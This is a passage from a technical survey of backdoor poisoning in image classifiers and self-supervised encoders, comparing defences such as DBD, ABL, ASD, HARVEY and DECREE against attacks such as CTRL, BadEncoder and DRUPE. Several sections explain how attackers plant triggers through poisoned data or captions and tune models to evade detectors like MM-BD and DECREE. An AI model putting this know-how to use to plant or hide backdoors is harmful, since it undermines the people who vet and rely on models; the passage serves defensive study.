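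The stronger trigger had a drawback for the attacker, because other words could also activate the backdoor. Li and colleagues tested 20 other positive words, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", as substitute triggers. Their median success rate was 42%, compared with 13% in models whose trigger was the neutral phrase "Tell me seriously". A separate filter that removes words that don't fit the rest of the text also caught both trigger words. It checks each input as it arrives, so it can protect a model in use, but a buyer cannot use it to determine whether the model contains a backdoor.

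## Decoupled training and the assumption that triggers need labels to be learned

Decoupled training prevents a backdoor from forming while a network trains, so the defender needs the training set and control over training rather than a finished model. The defender does not need to identify the target class.

Huang and colleagues, who proposed decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD), plotted the features of poisoned CIFAR-10 images and found that ordinary training gathered them into a separate cluster. They attribute this to training the feature extractor and the classifier together, with labels. The poisoned images all have the same label, so giving them similar features lowers the loss, and the trigger is the easiest shared feature to learn. If the extractor trains without labels, nothing connects the trigger to the target class.

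### Three stages of training

DBD first removes all the labels and trains the feature extractor with SimCLR, a common method of self-supervised learning. SimCLR makes two altered copies of every picture in a batch by randomly cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring it. If z_i and z_j are the features of two copies of the same picture, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ],

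where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum covers every other copy in the batch. The loss is low when the two copies have similar features and copies of other pictures have different ones. With 512 pictures in a batch, the network has to match each copy with the right one among 1,023 others. Position and colour vary between copies, so features that respond to shape and texture work best, and pictures of similar objects end up close together.

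The defender then freezes the extractor and trains only the final classifier, using all the pictures and their labels. Suppose an attacker added the trigger to a picture of a dog and relabelled it "cat". If the picture's features resemble those of other dog pictures, the classifier gives "cat" a low probability, so the picture has a high loss. DBD keeps the labels of the half of the pictures with the lowest loss and discards the other labels.

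The loss in this stage is symmetric cross-entropy (SCE), which comes from research on wrongly labelled data. Ordinary cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the picture's label. SCE adds a second term with the roles of prediction and label reversed. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, show that this term equals C(1 − p), where C is a constant. With the weights that Huang and colleagues use,

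SCE = 0.1 × (−ln p) + C(1 − p).

Both terms fall as p rises, so for a given network SCE and ordinary cross-entropy rank the pictures in the same order. DBD always keeps half of the pictures, so SCE can improve the selection only by changing how the classifier learns. With C = 11.5, the value Zhao and Wressnegger give for CIFAR-10, the gradient that raises the label's logit when p is 0.01 is 0.99 for ordinary cross-entropy and 0.21 for SCE. When p is 0.5, the gradients are 0.5 and 2.9. Training with SCE therefore concentrates on labels that already fit the picture fairly well and does little to teach the classifier to label a dog "cat".

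Finally, the defender unfreezes the network and fine-tunes all of it with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, which means that it learns from labelled and unlabelled pictures together. MixMatch guesses a label for each unlabelled picture from the network's own predictions and blends pairs of pictures along with their labels. Its loss is

cross-entropy on labelled pictures + λ × (prediction − guessed label)² on unlabelled ones.

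DBD repeats the selection after every pass through the data. Once it removes the false label from the triggered dog image, MixMatch will probably predict "dog", and training on that prediction trains the network to ignore the trigger.

### Three assumptions about unlabelled training

DBD depends on three assumptions that can fail separately: random alterations damage the trigger, the extractor places poisoned images near their true class, and the labels on those images then look wrong.

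The argument about random alterations is convincing for a small patch, because cropping often removes it. A cartoon blended into the whole picture is harder to remove, since part of it remains in every crop. Zhao and Wressnegger's tests of D-ST, a 2022 defence that looks for poisoned pictures by how much such alterations change their features, support this. On a ResNet-18 network, D-ST reduced BadNets' success rate to 0.01%, but the blended attack still succeeded on 55.48% of pictures and WaNet on 99.72%.

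Huang and colleagues support the assumption about true classes with two-dimensional maps of the features. After SimCLR training, poisoned images from BadNets and from Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack were spread out and close to images of their true classes. These maps are only rough evidence, and they cover only two attacks. An attacker can also design poisoned data specifically for self-supervised learning.

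For dirty-label attacks, the assumption about labels follows from the other two. If the features of a dog image with a trigger still look like a dog's, the label "cat" is just a mistake. This reasoning doesn't apply to clean-label attacks, because their labels are correct.

### Results with and without the unlabelled stage

The main CIFAR-10 tests used a ResNet-18 network with "cat" as the target class. The attacker poisoned 5% of the data in the dirty-label attacks and 25% of the cat images in the clean-label attack. The table shows percentages, with clean accuracy before the slash and attack success rate after it. The middle rows show results for versions of DBD with parts removed or replaced.

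| Training method | BadNets | WaNet | Blended | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.92 / 100 | 94.29 / 98.64 | 94.14 / 98.25 | 94.82 / 99.19 |
| DBD, but extractor trained with labels | 93.66 / 100 | 81.91 / 98.40 | 93.47 / 99.93 | 90.70 / 98.50 |
| Unlabelled extractor, classifier trained with cross-entropy | 82.25 / 5.20 | 80.29 / 9.48 | 81.85 / 12.19 | 82.08 / 5.87 |
| Unlabelled extractor, classifier trained with SCE | 82.34 / 5.12 | 81.15 / 7.08 | 82.30 / 6.24 | 81.81 / 5.43 |
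| As above, classifier then tuned on the low-loss half | 78.94 / 4.02 | 78.51 / 5.87 | 78.78 / 3.70 | 77.44 / 1.44 |
| Full DBD | 92.41 / 0.96 | 91.20 / 0.39 | 92.18 / 1.73 | 91.45 / 0.34 |

DBD reduced every attack's success rate to below 2% and lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, success rates were at most 0.33%, with almost no loss of accuracy. DBD also worked with two other self-supervised methods in place of SimCLR.

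DBD depends on its unlabelled stage. When Huang and colleagues trained the extractor with labels and kept the rest of DBD, BadNets still succeeded on every picture. With unlabelled training, its success rate was only 5% to 12%, even though the classifier then trained on all the false labels. Those rates probably include ordinary mistakes, since a classifier that is wrong 18% of the time would give any particular wrong class to about 2% of pictures if its mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong classes.

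The difference in this comparison could come from removing the labels or from SimCLR's changes to the pictures, which are much heavier than the cropping and flipping used in ordinary training. Huang and colleagues did not train an extractor with labels on recoloured and blurred pictures, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

The semi-supervised stage mainly restores accuracy. Without it, the network classified only about four-fifths of clean images correctly. Using SCE mattered less, although it roughly halved the blended attack's success rate before fine-tuning.

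### Clean-label poisoning

In a clean-label attack, a poisoned picture labelled "cat" does show a cat, so its label need not have a high loss. The attack by Turner and colleagues is a partial exception because it distorts the pictures before adding the trigger. Huang and colleagues argue that the distorted cats resemble pictures of various other classes to a network. That would scatter them in feature space and make some of their labels look wrong.

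The distortion helped the filter only slightly. Among the pictures labelled "cat" with the highest losses, 33% to 43% were poisoned, depending on how many the filter removed, compared with the 25% expected from random selection. For WaNet, at least 97% were poisoned.

Yet when DBD selected half of the whole dataset, only 13 of the 1,250 clean-label poisoned pictures kept their labels. This may be because the target class was cats, which are usually the hardest CIFAR-10 class to recognise. Many clean cats therefore also have a high loss, and few cats of any kind may have reached the low-loss half. If so, DBD would protect less well against an attack on an easier target class.

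Training the extractor without labels provides a separate defence. With the extractor frozen, the clean-label attack succeeded on only 5.43% of pictures, even though the classifier had trained on every poisoned picture with its label. The classifier can use only the features it receives from the extractor, and these evidently contained little information about the trigger.

Fine-tuning weakens this protection because it allows the extractor to change. Removing the label also achieves less than it does in a dirty-label attack, because MixMatch may assign the label "cat" to a poisoned cat, which restores the connection between the trigger and the target class. Zhao and Wressnegger point out that dirty-label datasets can also contain correctly labelled poisoned pictures, since an attacker who selects pictures at random will include some that already belong to the target class. They found that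 such pictures can keep a low loss and let the network relearn the backdoor during fine-tuning.

### An attacker who knows about DBD

Huang and colleagues also tested a trigger designed to make triggered images form their own cluster without labels. They assumed the attacker had the whole clean dataset and knew the network's architecture. The attacker trained a feature extractor with SimCLR, then adjusted the trigger to bring the features of triggered images close together and move them away from the centre of each class. The trigger could change every pixel and did not have to be hard to see.

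Without a defence, this attack succeeded on 99.70% of pictures. With DBD it succeeded on 1.02%, and clean accuracy was 93.21%.

The attacker had generous access to data but optimised the trigger against only one finished extractor, and the defender trained a new one from different random weights. Huang and colleagues give this as the likely reason the attack failed. A stronger attacker could optimise the trigger against many extractors, or account for the random alterations and the effect of poisoned pictures on training. The result shows that triggers made for one extractor transfer poorly to another, but it is little evidence of how the defence would fare against an attacker who prepares for this.

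### Independent tests of DBD

Two groups with competing defences tested DBD on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, used the original experiments' target class and poisoning rates. Zhao and Wressnegger used "aeroplane" as the target and poisoned 10% of the data, or half of the target class in the clean-label attack. The table shows the percentage of triggered pictures on which each attack succeeded against DBD.

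| Attack | Huang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Zhao and Wressnegger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.96 | 0.8 | 14.65 |
| Blended | 1.73 | 0.7 | 99.91 |
| WaNet | 0.39 | 0 | 15.27 |
| Clean-label | 0.34 | 0.1 | 100 |
| IAD | not tested | 100 | 83.23 |

Gao and colleagues confirmed the original results for all four attacks on CIFAR-10, but DBD failed completely against IAD, which the original paper did not test. It also failed against the blended attack, which succeeded 99.9% of the time on traffic signs and 100% of the time on a subset of ImageNet. Huang and colleagues had measured a success rate of 0.16% for a blended attack on their own ImageNet subset.

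Gao and colleagues blame the stage in which the classifier trains on the whole poisoned dataset. That stage can't be the full explanation, because attack success rates were only 5% to 7% after the same stage in the original ablation. A classifier on top of a frozen extractor can learn a backdoor only if the extractor's features already distinguish triggered pictures from others, so if the classifier learned the backdoor at this stage, the earlier unlabelled stage must have preserved the trigger in the features.

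Zhao and Wressnegger also measured what share of the poisoned images DBD's filter placed in the high-loss half. The filter caught about 85% for BadNets and WaNet, the two attacks that DBD mostly stopped. It caught 50.46% for the clean-label attack, no better than a random split, and only 42% for the blended attack and IAD.

The results on TinyImageNet were much worse. All six attacks succeeded every time, and the filter caught between 0.38% and 4.11% of the poisoned pictures. Almost all the poisoned pictures were in the low-loss half, so the classifier had fitted their false labels more easily than most correct ones. This contradicts the assumption that poisoned labels look like noise, and it suggests that the extractor had learned the trigger without labels. Zhao and Wressnegger suggest that the losses of clean and poisoned pictures overlap because clean features are hard to learn on this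 dataset, but overlapping losses would put about half of the poisoned pictures in the high-loss half.

It is unclear why Zhao and Wressnegger's CIFAR-10 results differ so much from the other two sets. The higher poisoning rate is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Huang and colleagues report that DBD still worked when the attacker poisoned 20% of the data. Aeroplanes may be an easier class than cats, which would let more poisoned pictures into the low-loss half. Zhao and Wressnegger also trained the extractor for 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 in Huang and colleagues' main experiments, and the longer training might have helped the extractor learn the trigger. No one has tested these explanations separately.

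DBD can also reduce accuracy when the data are clean. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, trained WRN-16-1, a much smaller network, on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data. The network reached 91.19% accuracy with ordinary training and 70.10% with DBD. Zhao and Wressnegger found similarly low accuracy for this architecture, between about 64% and 71%, on poisoned data. In their tests, DBD was also much slower, taking 19.25 hours on CIFAR-10 against 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

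### Defences based on how quickly networks learn triggers

DBD assumes that poisoned pictures will have a high loss, but many other training defences start from the opposite observation. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) introduced ABL, which keeps the labels and aims to train a clean model directly on the poisoned data. ABL assumes that a network trained with labels learns poisoned pictures faster than clean ones, so the poisoned pictures should have an unusually low loss early in training.

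Both expectations can be right, because the extractors differ. In ordinary training, the extractor can quickly develop a feature for the trigger, which makes the false label easy to fit. If DBD's unlabelled stage works, the frozen extractor has no such feature, and the same label is hard to fit. In the TinyImageNet results, the frozen extractor still has a trigger feature, so poisoned pictures have a low loss, as ABL expects, and DBD keeps their labels.

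ABL trains on the whole dataset for 20 passes and isolates the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss. It then continues training on the rest and finally raises the loss on the isolated pictures, so that the network unlearns the connection between trigger and label. ABL needs to isolate only some of the poisoned pictures, but if the dataset has none, the network unlearns clean pictures instead. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, this reduced accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data to 70.35%, almost as low as with DBD.

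Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, describe the attack as a confounder, a hidden common cause that changes both the picture and its label. Their defence, CBD (causality-inspired backdoor defence), trains two networks. The first trains for only about five passes, long enough to learn the backdoor but not most of the ordinary task. The second trains to have features that are statistically independent of the first network's features. CBD also gives each picture x a weight based on the losses of the two networks:

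weight = loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network).

A poisoned picture with a loss of 0.01 in the first network and 2 in the second has a weight of about 0.005, so it barely affects the second network. A difficult clean picture with a loss of 2 in both has a weight of 0.5. CBD shares ABL's assumption about speed and, like methods based on feature masks, also assumes that backdoor and benign features are separable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first network may learn some ordinary features too, and that forcing the second to avoid them may discard useful information.

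ASD (adaptively splitting dataset), by Gao and colleagues, combines the two expectations about loss. It starts with ten trusted pictures per class and gradually keeps the labels of more low-loss pictures, using the rest without labels. This leaves out difficult clean pictures, whose loss is as high as that of poisoned ones. To identify them, ASD trains a temporary copy of the network for one pass over the whole dataset. The loss of poisoned pictures falls faster than that of difficult clean ones, so ASD keeps the labels of the pictures whose loss falls least.

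ASD drops DBD's self-supervised stage and took less than a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10. It kept attack success rates at or below 1.7% in the main tests, including 1.3% for IAD. However, it needs trusted pictures to start from, and when four of the 100 starting pictures were poisoned, the blended attack succeeded on 99.9% of pictures and the clean-label attack on 98.9%. In another version, Gao and colleagues replaced the trusted CIFAR-10 pictures with 100 clean ImageNet pictures, and attack success rates stayed below 4%.

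HARVEY, the method of Zhao and Wressnegger, trains a network to be good at the backdoor and bad at the ordinary task. It starts with the half of the dataset that has the lowest loss, which should contain most of the poisoned pictures. It then repeatedly trains on the suspected pictures, unlearns the others and sorts the dataset again. HARVEY sorts by the reversed term of SCE alone and treats a picture as poisoned if this term, C(1 − p), is below C/2, meaning the network gives the picture's label a probability above one half. By the end, many clean pictures of the target class also have a low loss, so HARVEY uses a network from the first round to recover them. It discards the remaining suspects and trains a new network with ordinary labels.

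Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with ABL and CBD on the same ResNet-18 networks. The table shows the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Attack | ABL | CBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 1.48 | 0.56 |
| Blended | 6.59 | 5.77 | 0.58 |
| WaNet | 55.81 | 32.73 | 1.22 |
| Clean-label | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| IAD | 6.32 | 69.10 | 0.77 |

ABL and CBD did worst on WaNet or IAD, which change the pixels differently in each picture. Networks may learn such triggers more slowly than a fixed patch, which would weaken the assumption both methods share. HARVEY relies on the same assumption but strengthens the backdoor over many rounds, so a poor first selection may matter less. It took less than an hour on CIFAR-10. HARVEY's own developers reported these results, although they tried several settings for ABL and CBD.

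The assumption about speed can also be unhelpful when a user starts from an existing network. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that ABL greatly reduced accuracy when the feature extractor had already been trained on other data. DBD is also unsuitable in this case because it requires training the whole extractor with self-supervision.

Zhu and colleagues also assume that triggers are easy to learn, but they do not divide the dataset. Their method, Trapping and Removing (TR), adds a short branch of two or three convolutional layers connecting the input directly to the final classifier. Early in training, this branch learned the backdoor faster than the main network did and learned less about ordinary pictures. TR combines the predictions of both branches during training and adds losses that push their features and predictions apart. After training, the defender removes the short branch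 and the backdoor it has learned.

On CIFAR-10, TR reduced the success rates of BadNets, the blended attack, WaNet and IAD to at most 1.33%. The network's accuracy on unpoisoned data was 90.37%, less than one percentage point below ordinary training. A difference in learning speed was again not enough to stop WaNet. Without the losses that keep each branch learning in the same direction as before, the main network eventually learned the warp, and the attack succeeded on about 84% of images. Zhu and colleagues expect triggers with more complex meaning, which an attacker optimises during training, may also escape the short branch.

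*TimeGuard* (2026) describes PDB, a 2024 defence in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a reversible change of labels. For example, the network might learn to answer "truck" for a dog carrying the defender's trigger. When the network is in use, the defender adds this trigger to every input and translates the answer back. PDB makes no assumption about which pictures the network learns first, but it works only if the defender's trigger overrides the attacker's. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, PDB reduced the success rate of BadNets to 0.21% and that of the blended attack to 0.95%. However, it used 10% of the training data as trusted examples, and accuracy on unpoisoned data fell to 82.60%.

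## Backdoors learned without labels

DBD assumes that a feature extractor trained without labels cannot connect a trigger with the target class. This assumption can fail if the trigger appears only on pictures of that class. For example, if only pictures of geese contain the trigger, the extractor can learn to associate it with geese without any labels. Several groups have shown that self-supervised training can produce a working backdoor this way.

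### How a trigger becomes a shared feature

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR train the extractor (usually called an encoder in this literature) to match two randomly altered views of each picture. A pattern that survives cropping and recolouring looks nearly the same in both views, so the encoder can easily match them by detecting that pattern.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, give a simple model of how the trigger then becomes tied to the content around it. Suppose the features of a goose picture x carrying a trigger r are a mixture, (1 − α)A(x) + αA(r), and let x⁺ and r⁺ stand for the picture and trigger in the second view. The similarity between the two views is then

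(1 − α)² A(x)·A(x⁺) + α² A(r)·A(r⁺) + α(1 − α)[A(x)·A(r⁺) + A(r)·A(x⁺)].

Training increases this sum, and the last part grows when the trigger's features resemble the goose's. If α is 0.2, the total weight of that part is 0.32, compared with 0.64 for matching the goose with itself. After training, adding the trigger to a picture of a dog should move its features towards those of geese. The model assumes that features mix linearly, which is only roughly true of real encoders.

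Whether a backdoor needs false labels therefore depends on the content of the images that carry the trigger. A BadNets attack puts the trigger on images of many classes, so the trigger isn't tied to any particular content, and only the false labels can connect it to the target class. If the trigger appears on only one class, it can become tied to that class's content without false labels.

### Poisoned pictures

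Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, pasted a square patch at random positions on half the pictures of one class, the target class, in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This altered about 650 pictures, or 0.5% of the data. The attacker had no control over training. They trained encoders without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to each one using a small set of clean, labelled pictures. To test the attack, they added the patch to the test pictures and counted how many from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class. The table shows averages over ten pairs of target class and trigger.

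| Training method | Task | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Match two views | 22.8 | 461.1 |
| BYOL | Match two views | 15.4 | 1,442.3 |
| MSF | Match views and similar pictures | 13.0 | 830.2 |
| Jigsaw | Put shuffled pieces in order | 47.4 | 57.6 |
| RotNet | Recognise how far a picture is rotated | 48.8 | 62.8 |

For the three methods that match views, the attack succeeded on average on between 9% and 29% of the 4,950 test pictures from other classes. The number of pictures classified as the target varied widely, from 14 with MSF and the target "Rottweiler" to 3,682 with BYOL and "gas mask".

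The contrast between methods fits the explanation about matching views, but Jigsaw and RotNet also learned much less overall. Their classifiers recognised only about 20% of clean pictures, against 50% to 62% for the others, so they may simply have been too weak to learn the trigger. In a more informative control test, Saha and colleagues let the patch appear in only one of the two views. The count for MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52, so the attack seems to need the trigger in both views.

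Li and colleagues designed a stronger attack, CTRL, using a faint pattern that repeats across the whole picture, so that part of it remains after cropping. They poisoned 1% of the data, using only pictures of the target class. The table compares CTRL's percentage success rates with those of Saha and colleagues' patch in the same experiments. The three figures in each cell are for SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, which also matches views.

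| Dataset | CTRL | Randomly placed patch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 / 61.9 / 74.9 | 33.2 / 46.2 / 53.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8 / 42.3 / 83.9 | 4.2 / 6.3 / 4.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | 20.4 / 37.9 / 39.2 | 10.2 / 7.6 / 5.5 |

When the researchers always put the patch in the same corner, its success rate on CIFAR-10 was about 11%, hardly better than guessing. This supports Huang and colleagues' argument that random alterations stop an encoder from learning a small patch, but CTRL shows that it does not hold for every trigger.

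Li and colleagues conclude that self-supervised and supervised learning are about equally vulnerable, but this overstates how well their attack, CTRL, works. Their reported success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 required a stronger test-time trigger than their main comparison used. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, CTRL succeeded on only about half of the pictures, whereas BadNets needs just 0.15% in supervised training. On CIFAR-100, poisoning 1% of the data means poisoning 500 pictures, as many as the target class contains.

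CTRL also works differently from a supervised attack inside the network. As the trigger got stronger, the share of target-class pictures among the nearest neighbours of triggered ones rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0, and CTRL's success rate followed much the same pattern. In a supervised attack, the success rate reached about 100% and stayed there. A very strong trigger dominates the features and pulls pictures away from the target class. This makes CTRL fail, but a supervised attack still works because false labels have taught the classifier to associate the trigger with the target class.

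This is a problem for detectors that rely on a trigger having its own direction in feature space. SCAn, the detector from *Demon in the Variant*, looks for triggered inputs whose features form a separate group. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it caught 63% of inputs with CTRL's pattern when the network had learned the pattern with labels, but only 28% when the network had learned it without labels.

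Later attacks support the explanation based on content and alterations. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports success rates on ImageNet-100 1.2% to 45.9% higher than those of earlier data-poisoning attacks. The attack evaded existing detectors, but a defence that stopped the trigger and the target content from occurring together removed the backdoor.

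Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, found that invisible triggers made for supervised learning often work poorly on self-supervised encoders because the triggers resemble the random alterations these encoders learn to ignore. Triggers optimised to differ from those alterations worked well.

### Consequences for DBD

Huang and colleagues exclude attacks on self-supervised learning from DBD's scope because, they say, the attacker must control more than the data. This is wrong for the attack by Saha and colleagues, in which the attacker only contributes images. The later CTRL attack also works through the data alone. Both attacks show that an encoder trained without labels can still contain a backdoor. They defeat DBD as a whole only if the backdoor also survives the filtering and fine-tuning that follow.

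In principle, the filter offers little protection against CTRL, which, like other clean-label attacks, poisons only correctly labelled pictures. If the target is "cat", every training picture can be in the right place in feature space while the encoder still learns to move dog pictures containing the trigger towards cats.

Fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor without removing it. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network instead of only the classifier, CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.3% to 71.7%. DBD's fine-tuning differs because it uses MixMatch and the poisoned pictures are still in the dataset. An attacker can also use unlabelled pictures at this stage. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) describes a backdoor attack on semi-supervised learning that poisons only the unlabelled pictures. This attack also relies on target-class pictures and a trigger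 that survives cropping.

The best evidence for DBD comes from *Training with More Confidence* (2022), which tested it on CIFAR-10 against six attacks and found success rates below 2% for all six. One was SIG, which overlays faint stripes on the whole picture and, in its original form, poisons only correctly labelled pictures of the target class. SIG therefore shares the main properties that CTRL exploits, yet DBD reduced its success rate from 99.08% to 1.51%. However, SIG was designed for supervised learning, and its stripes may survive recolouring less well than CTRL's trigger. Neither Saha and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested their attacks against DBD, so it is uncertain whether the full method would stop them.

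A user could choose Jigsaw or RotNet, which don't match views, but they are too inaccurate to be attractive. Saha and colleagues instead trained a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean, unlabelled pictures. With a quarter of ImageNet-100 as clean data, the average number of pictures wrongly assigned to the target class fell from 1,683 to 38, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. DBD's intended users could not do this because they have no clean set.

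### Captions that act as labels

CLIP, an OpenAI model, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give matching pictures and captions similar features. A user can then classify a picture without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) added a small patch to various images and paired them with captions about the target class. They trained CLIP models on three million captioned images from the internet. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the models classified about half of the images with the patch as the target class, out of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Two images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two images without it.

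A larger dataset gave little protection. The effect of 300 poisoned pairs stayed about the same when the researchers varied the dataset from 50,000 to three million pairs, so it depended mainly on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share. Larger models were also easier to attack.

This attack needs far less poison than CTRL, probably because the caption works like a false label. Data without class labels can therefore still contain supervision that an attacker can exploit. But the attack doesn't test DBD's claim, since DBD trains its encoder on images alone. Carlini and Terzis also found that the backdoor sometimes worked in zero-shot classification but not in a classifier trained on the same encoder's features.

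### Encoders that the attacker trains

Many users download an encoder and train only a small classifier on its features. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, showed that this classifier can inherit a backdoor even if nobody tampers with its training. Their attacker modifies a finished encoder so that any picture with the trigger has features like those of a chosen picture, such as a particular traffic sign, while the features of other pictures hardly change. In a traffic-sign classifier built on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99% of triggered pictures. Most classifiers lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on pictures without the trigger. The attack also worked on encoders released by Google and OpenAI.

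*Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, by Tao, Wang and colleagues, introduces DRUPE, a later attack of this kind designed to hide the traces that BadEncoder leaves in feature space. DRUPE spreads the features of triggered pictures among those of clean ones instead of gathering them in one spot. The average similarity between triggered pictures was 0.39, against 0.96 for BadEncoder and about 0.3 for clean pictures. The attack still succeeded on 97.65% of triggered pictures on average. In one test, training the whole network on the user's task, instead of only the classifier, reduced DRUPE's success rate from 96.72% to 48.55%.

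Both attacks matter to people who download an encoder and need to know whether it is safe. Neither is evidence against DBD, because DBD users train the encoder themselves.

### Searching for a trigger without classes

Neural Cleanse and MM-BD both work class by class, but an encoder outputs only features, with no classes or logits, so neither method can run on it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) points out that the attacker's target may be the features of any picture, and a defender cannot try every possible picture the way Neural Cleanse tries every class.

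Inspecting a classifier trained on top of the encoder works only if the classifier's task includes the target. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using an encoder whose target was a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse gave a digit classifier an anomaly index of 2.18, just above its threshold of 2. Classifiers of traffic signs and everyday objects built on the same encoder scored 1.49 and 1.23. Knowing the right task may still not be enough, since Jia and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse missed their backdoored classifiers. In zero-shot classification, there is no separate classifier to inspect.

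Feng and colleagues therefore built DECREE, which searches for a patch that makes different pictures look alike to the encoder. In one backdoored encoder, the average similarity between pictures rose from 0.24 to 0.99 when they carried the trigger. The same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder. DECREE solves

minimise |m|, subject to: average cos(A(x̃ᵢ), A(x̃ⱼ)) > 0.99,

where x̃ᵢ and x̃ⱼ are different pictures with the same mask and pattern added. The search resembles that of Neural Cleanse but needs no target class. Because it produces one mask per encoder, there are no other classes to compare it with. The defender instead reports a backdoor if the mask's size is below 10% of the maximum. DECREE thus drops the assumption that one class stands out but keeps the assumption that the trigger is small.

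DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones. The three it missed were backdoored with Carlini and Terzis's caption attack. A search took under half a minute. DECREE also worked with pictures from a different dataset, which matters because buyers often cannot see the original training data. These results cover only patch triggers, and they include encoders with a picture as the target only if the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

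DECREE missed both CTRL and the attack by Saha and colleagues, the two attacks that most directly challenge DBD's claim. The masks it found were about 23% of the maximum size. Feng and colleagues explain that DECREE missed CTRL because its trigger is not a patch, and missed the other attack because it succeeded too rarely. DECREE did detect CorruptEncoder, a data-poisoning attack with a patch trigger and a high success rate, so poisoned data does not by itself defeat the search.

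An attacker who trains the encoder can target DECREE's other assumption, that the encoder gives all triggered pictures similar embeddings. When Feng and colleagues trained encoders to keep these embeddings apart, the masks grew to 14% of the maximum and the backdoors escaped detection, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.73% to 69.90%. They concluded that it would be hard for an attacker to avoid detection while keeping a high success rate. DRUPE did so in tests by Tao and colleagues, where it succeeded on more than 97% of triggered pictures and DECREE found none of its ten backdoors, compared with all ten planted with BadEncoder.

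*SSL-Cleanse* (2023) also searches for triggers by their effect on an encoder's features, without labels or knowledge of the user's task. It then tries to remove the backdoor with an unlearning method based on clusters of images. This could let a platform check and repair an encoder before distributing it.

Several newer methods look for triggered or poisoned pictures instead of evaluating the encoder. *The Platonic Defense* (2026), a defence for self-supervised encoders, cites a 2025 method by Huang, Erfani and colleagues that looks for backdoor samples in image–text training. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) checks each picture as it arrives and needs no extra data or training.

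*DEFUSE* (2026) uses a generative model to reconstruct a picture from its features and checks whether the reconstruction has the same meaning as the original. If a trigger gives a picture of a dog the features of a truck, the reconstruction should look like a truck. Unlike DECREE, this test doesn't require the trigger to be small or triggered pictures to resemble one another. Like other checks on incoming pictures, it cannot vet an encoder before use.

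## Backdoors made to leave no visible trace in the model

A backdoor works if clean accuracy and attack success are both high. It does not need a small mask, a large margin or a separate cluster of features. These traces may only be common results of ordinary training. If so, an attacker who knows what a detector measures can try to remove the trace and keep the backdoor. Several groups have measured how much this reduces accuracy and attack success, and how much computing time it adds.

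### Flattening the target class's margin

Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD against an attacker who controls training and knows exactly how the detector works. The attacker kept training a backdoored CIFAR-10 network on the same poisoned data, with an added penalty on the target class's maximum margin. As the penalty grew, the target class stood out less, and at the strongest of the three penalties tested, MM-BD no longer detected the backdoor. The attack success rate fell moderately, and clean accuracy dropped.

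The maximum margin changes whenever the weights change, so the attacker has to search for it again throughout training. One pass through the data with this search took 62 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for all 60 passes of ordinary training. One extra pass was enough to hide the backdoor, so the added hour of computing is a minor obstacle for a dishonest supplier, though Wang and colleagues present it as a serious one.

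A more computationally intensive version also raises the other classes' margins, so that the target class's margin doesn't stand out. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 88.75% and an attack success rate of 96.04%. MM-BD gave it a p-value of 0.34, far above the threshold of 0.05. Ordinary backdoored networks in the same study had accuracies of about 91% to 92%, but a customer with no clean network for comparison would probably miss the difference. One pass took 642 minutes because the attacker had to search for the maximum margin of each of the ten classes.

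These results count against the strong form of the overfitting hypothesis, that training on a repeated trigger always produces an outsized margin. The adaptive attacker trained on the same repeated trigger and got a working backdoor without an outsized margin. The researchers had also produced a clean network with an outsized margin on "truck". An attacker can therefore raise or lower the margin without adding or removing a backdoor. Ordinary poisoned training usually produces a large margin, but the backdoor doesn't need one to work.

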